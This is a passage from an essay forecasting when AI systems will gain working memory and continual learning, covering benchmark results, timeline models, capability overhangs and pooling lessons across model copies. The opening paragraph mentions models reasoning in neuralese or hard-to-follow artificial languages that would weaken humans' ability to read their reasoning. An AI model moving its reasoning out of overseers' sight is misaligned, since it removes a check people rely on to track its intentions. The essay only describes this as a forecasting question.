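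With four months to go, that looks doubtful. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* reports that despite significant effort, no such model works at scale. A September 2026 version of *What is neuralese?* still describes reading a model's written reasoning as one of the few fairly reliable ways to track its intentions. A company could have an unannounced recurrent model, however. The scenario also allows for substitutes, such as efficient artificial languages that people find hard to follow. The shorthand Astra invented for its game notes is a small step in that direction, though people could still read it.

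The scenario's earlier predictions about memory were more accurate. Its leading model in early 2026 is bad at even simple long tasks, "like beating video games it hasn't played before". Leading models scored about 1% or less on ARC-AGI-3 that spring, but by September Astra had scored over 60% with only its own notes. In the scenario, a company is updating its best model's weights every day in January 2027. Cursor already retrains its coding model more than once a day, although that model is specialised, unlike the general model in the scenario.

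### Two ways to put memory in a forecast

Some forecasters extrapolate a smooth trend, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. They treat better memory as one of the many improvements that keep the trend going, so they see no need to predict a separate date for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason for this view. He argues that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at checking their own work and learn less from each experience, but he thinks these differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking.

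Other forecasters, including Patel, treat memory as a separate breakthrough with its own timeline. Patel saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but reasoned that seven years was a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall after 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying their training compute. Steven Byrnes goes further and expects AGI to need algorithms much more like the brain's, with no division between training and use.

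If $T_{\text{trend}}$ is the date at which the trend reaches the required level and $T_{\text{memory}}$ the date of the breakthrough, the two assumptions give

$$T_{\text{smooth}} = T_{\text{trend}}, \qquad T_{\text{separate}} = \max(T_{\text{trend}},\, T_{\text{memory}})$$

For example, suppose that in December 2026 the best agents can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, that this length doubles every four months, and that replacing an employee requires completing tasks of 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. Reaching that length would take log₂(1,000/40) ≈ 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months. Now suppose that replacing an employee also requires a breakthrough in memory, which is equally likely in any year and has a 50% chance of arriving within six years.

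| Assumption about memory | Median arrival |
|---|---|
| Part of the trend | June 2028 |
| A separate breakthrough | December 2032 |
| A separate breakthrough, with research five times faster from June 2028 | May 2029 |

All three rows use the same trend. In the second row, there is a 16% chance that the breakthrough comes by June 2028 and causes no delay. The third row is a simple version of Kokotajlo's reply to Patel, which was that once AI can do most AI research, a breakthrough that had looked likely for 2032 might come in the same year AI gained that ability. An experiment in November gives an early hint that AI can help with this kind of research. According to The Rio Times, Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the experiment tested maths rather than memory, and one success falls far short of showing a fivefold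 speed-up.

Past trends can't easily settle which assumption is right. METR's tasks may need little memory, in which case agents could continue along the trend for years without being able to hold a job. But the trend already includes at least one breakthrough, the training of models to reason before they answer. A forecaster who had added a separate waiting time for reasoning might have been too pessimistic.

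### A sudden gain from abilities already in place

The overhang argument is that if memory is a separate breakthrough, it might bring a large jump in capability, because the other abilities would already be there. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that connecting what models know from training with what they learn in context could produce a step change. It compares this with the training of reasoning models, after which the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, fell from about seven months to four or five. An agent that could keep track of its work for weeks would avoid the errors that build up each time software summarises its history, and could accumulate skills.

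The longer a breakthrough in memory takes while everything else improves, the larger the resulting jump in capability is likely to be. The ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate this on a small scale, since better memory took Astra almost to a perfect score but left the weaker Sol far short of one.

Better notes and retrieval could make the jump smaller. They already connect what a model learned last month to what it is doing now, so each improvement shrinks the overhang. If Patel is right that the first versions will be partly broken, users will also get the gain gradually. A commenter on the essay thinks the training data is a bigger obstacle, because books and documents rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A model trained on them may not know how to learn this way, even with the right hardware and architecture. Another commenter replied that deployment will supply such examples,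 but the first commenter meant the data needed to teach a model how to learn before it is deployed.

The cost of separate weights may also slow adoption. According to the essay, early uses are likely to be those where many people share an update, or where a company would pay for its own version. An employer that spends over $200,000 a year on a senior engineer might well pay for a model trained on its code and internal documents. An assistant for a single accountant would have to be much cheaper.

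### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel expects an even larger effect from copying. People can't merge their memories, but copies of a model could combine what each had learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. In June 2025 he thought such a system might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. In December he described Beren Millidge's suggestion for how this could work. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on them in batches.

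Pooling would help most with rare events. Suppose that one kind of tax dispute comes up once in every thousand months of work. An accountant has a 38% chance of meeting it in a 40-year career. If a thousand copies of an assistant are working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will meet it in a single month, and every copy could then know what to do.

But the returns diminish, as Patel himself points out. He doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the other 999,999 had missed, and guesses that the benefit might follow a power law. If mistakes fell in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, where *N* is the number of copies, a thousand copies would make half as many mistakes as one, but halving them again would take a million copies.

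Agents can already pool lessons in text. In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He calls such sites a giant shared scratchpad and wonders how agents might use them to influence new agents that arrive with no memories. One respondent to the survey suspects that AI companies' own agents already share a lot through code and files of written skills.

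Lessons stored in the weights are harder to pool because they can interfere with each other. Suppose two copies of the two-weight memory for clients' invoice preferences, where 1 means PDF and −1 means paper, both start at (0, 0). One copy learns that Hartley wants PDFs, which moves its weights to (1, 0), and the other learns that Grantley wants paper, which moves its weights to (−0.6, −0.8). Each copy is right about its own client. Averaging their weights gives (0.2, −0.4), which produces 0.2 for Hartley and −0.2 for Grantley. Adding the two changes produces 0.4 and −0.4, which is better but still far from 1 and −1. The weights (1, −2) would get both clients right, but to find them, a developer would have to train one memory on both.

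That kind of joint training would be expensive, even with only one pass through all the data. A thousand agents that each take in 80,000 tokens a day would accumulate 10 billion tokens over six months of work, and a million agents would accumulate 10 trillion. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Careful selection of the data could reduce the cost, but might discard the rare cases that make pooling worthwhile.

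New training could also damage old knowledge. *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, a 2026 conference paper by Xia, Tong and colleagues, reports that training on one field still causes severe forgetting even when the updates are narrow, particularly if the original training data is unavailable. They describe the forgetting as "long-tailed", so it may affect uncommon knowledge most.

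Some lessons should stay separate. If one office bills by the hour and another by the project, the central model has to keep each rule tied to its office, and it mustn't reveal one client's confidential terms to another.

Even a successful merge might not stay useful for long. Mowshowitz points out that AI companies release better models every few months. A customer whose lessons were in the old weights would have to pay to train them into the new model or keep using the old one. If an assistant needed six months to learn an accountant's habits, she could face that choice before it had finished. If she kept those habits in a file of notes instead, she could give it to the new model the day it came out.
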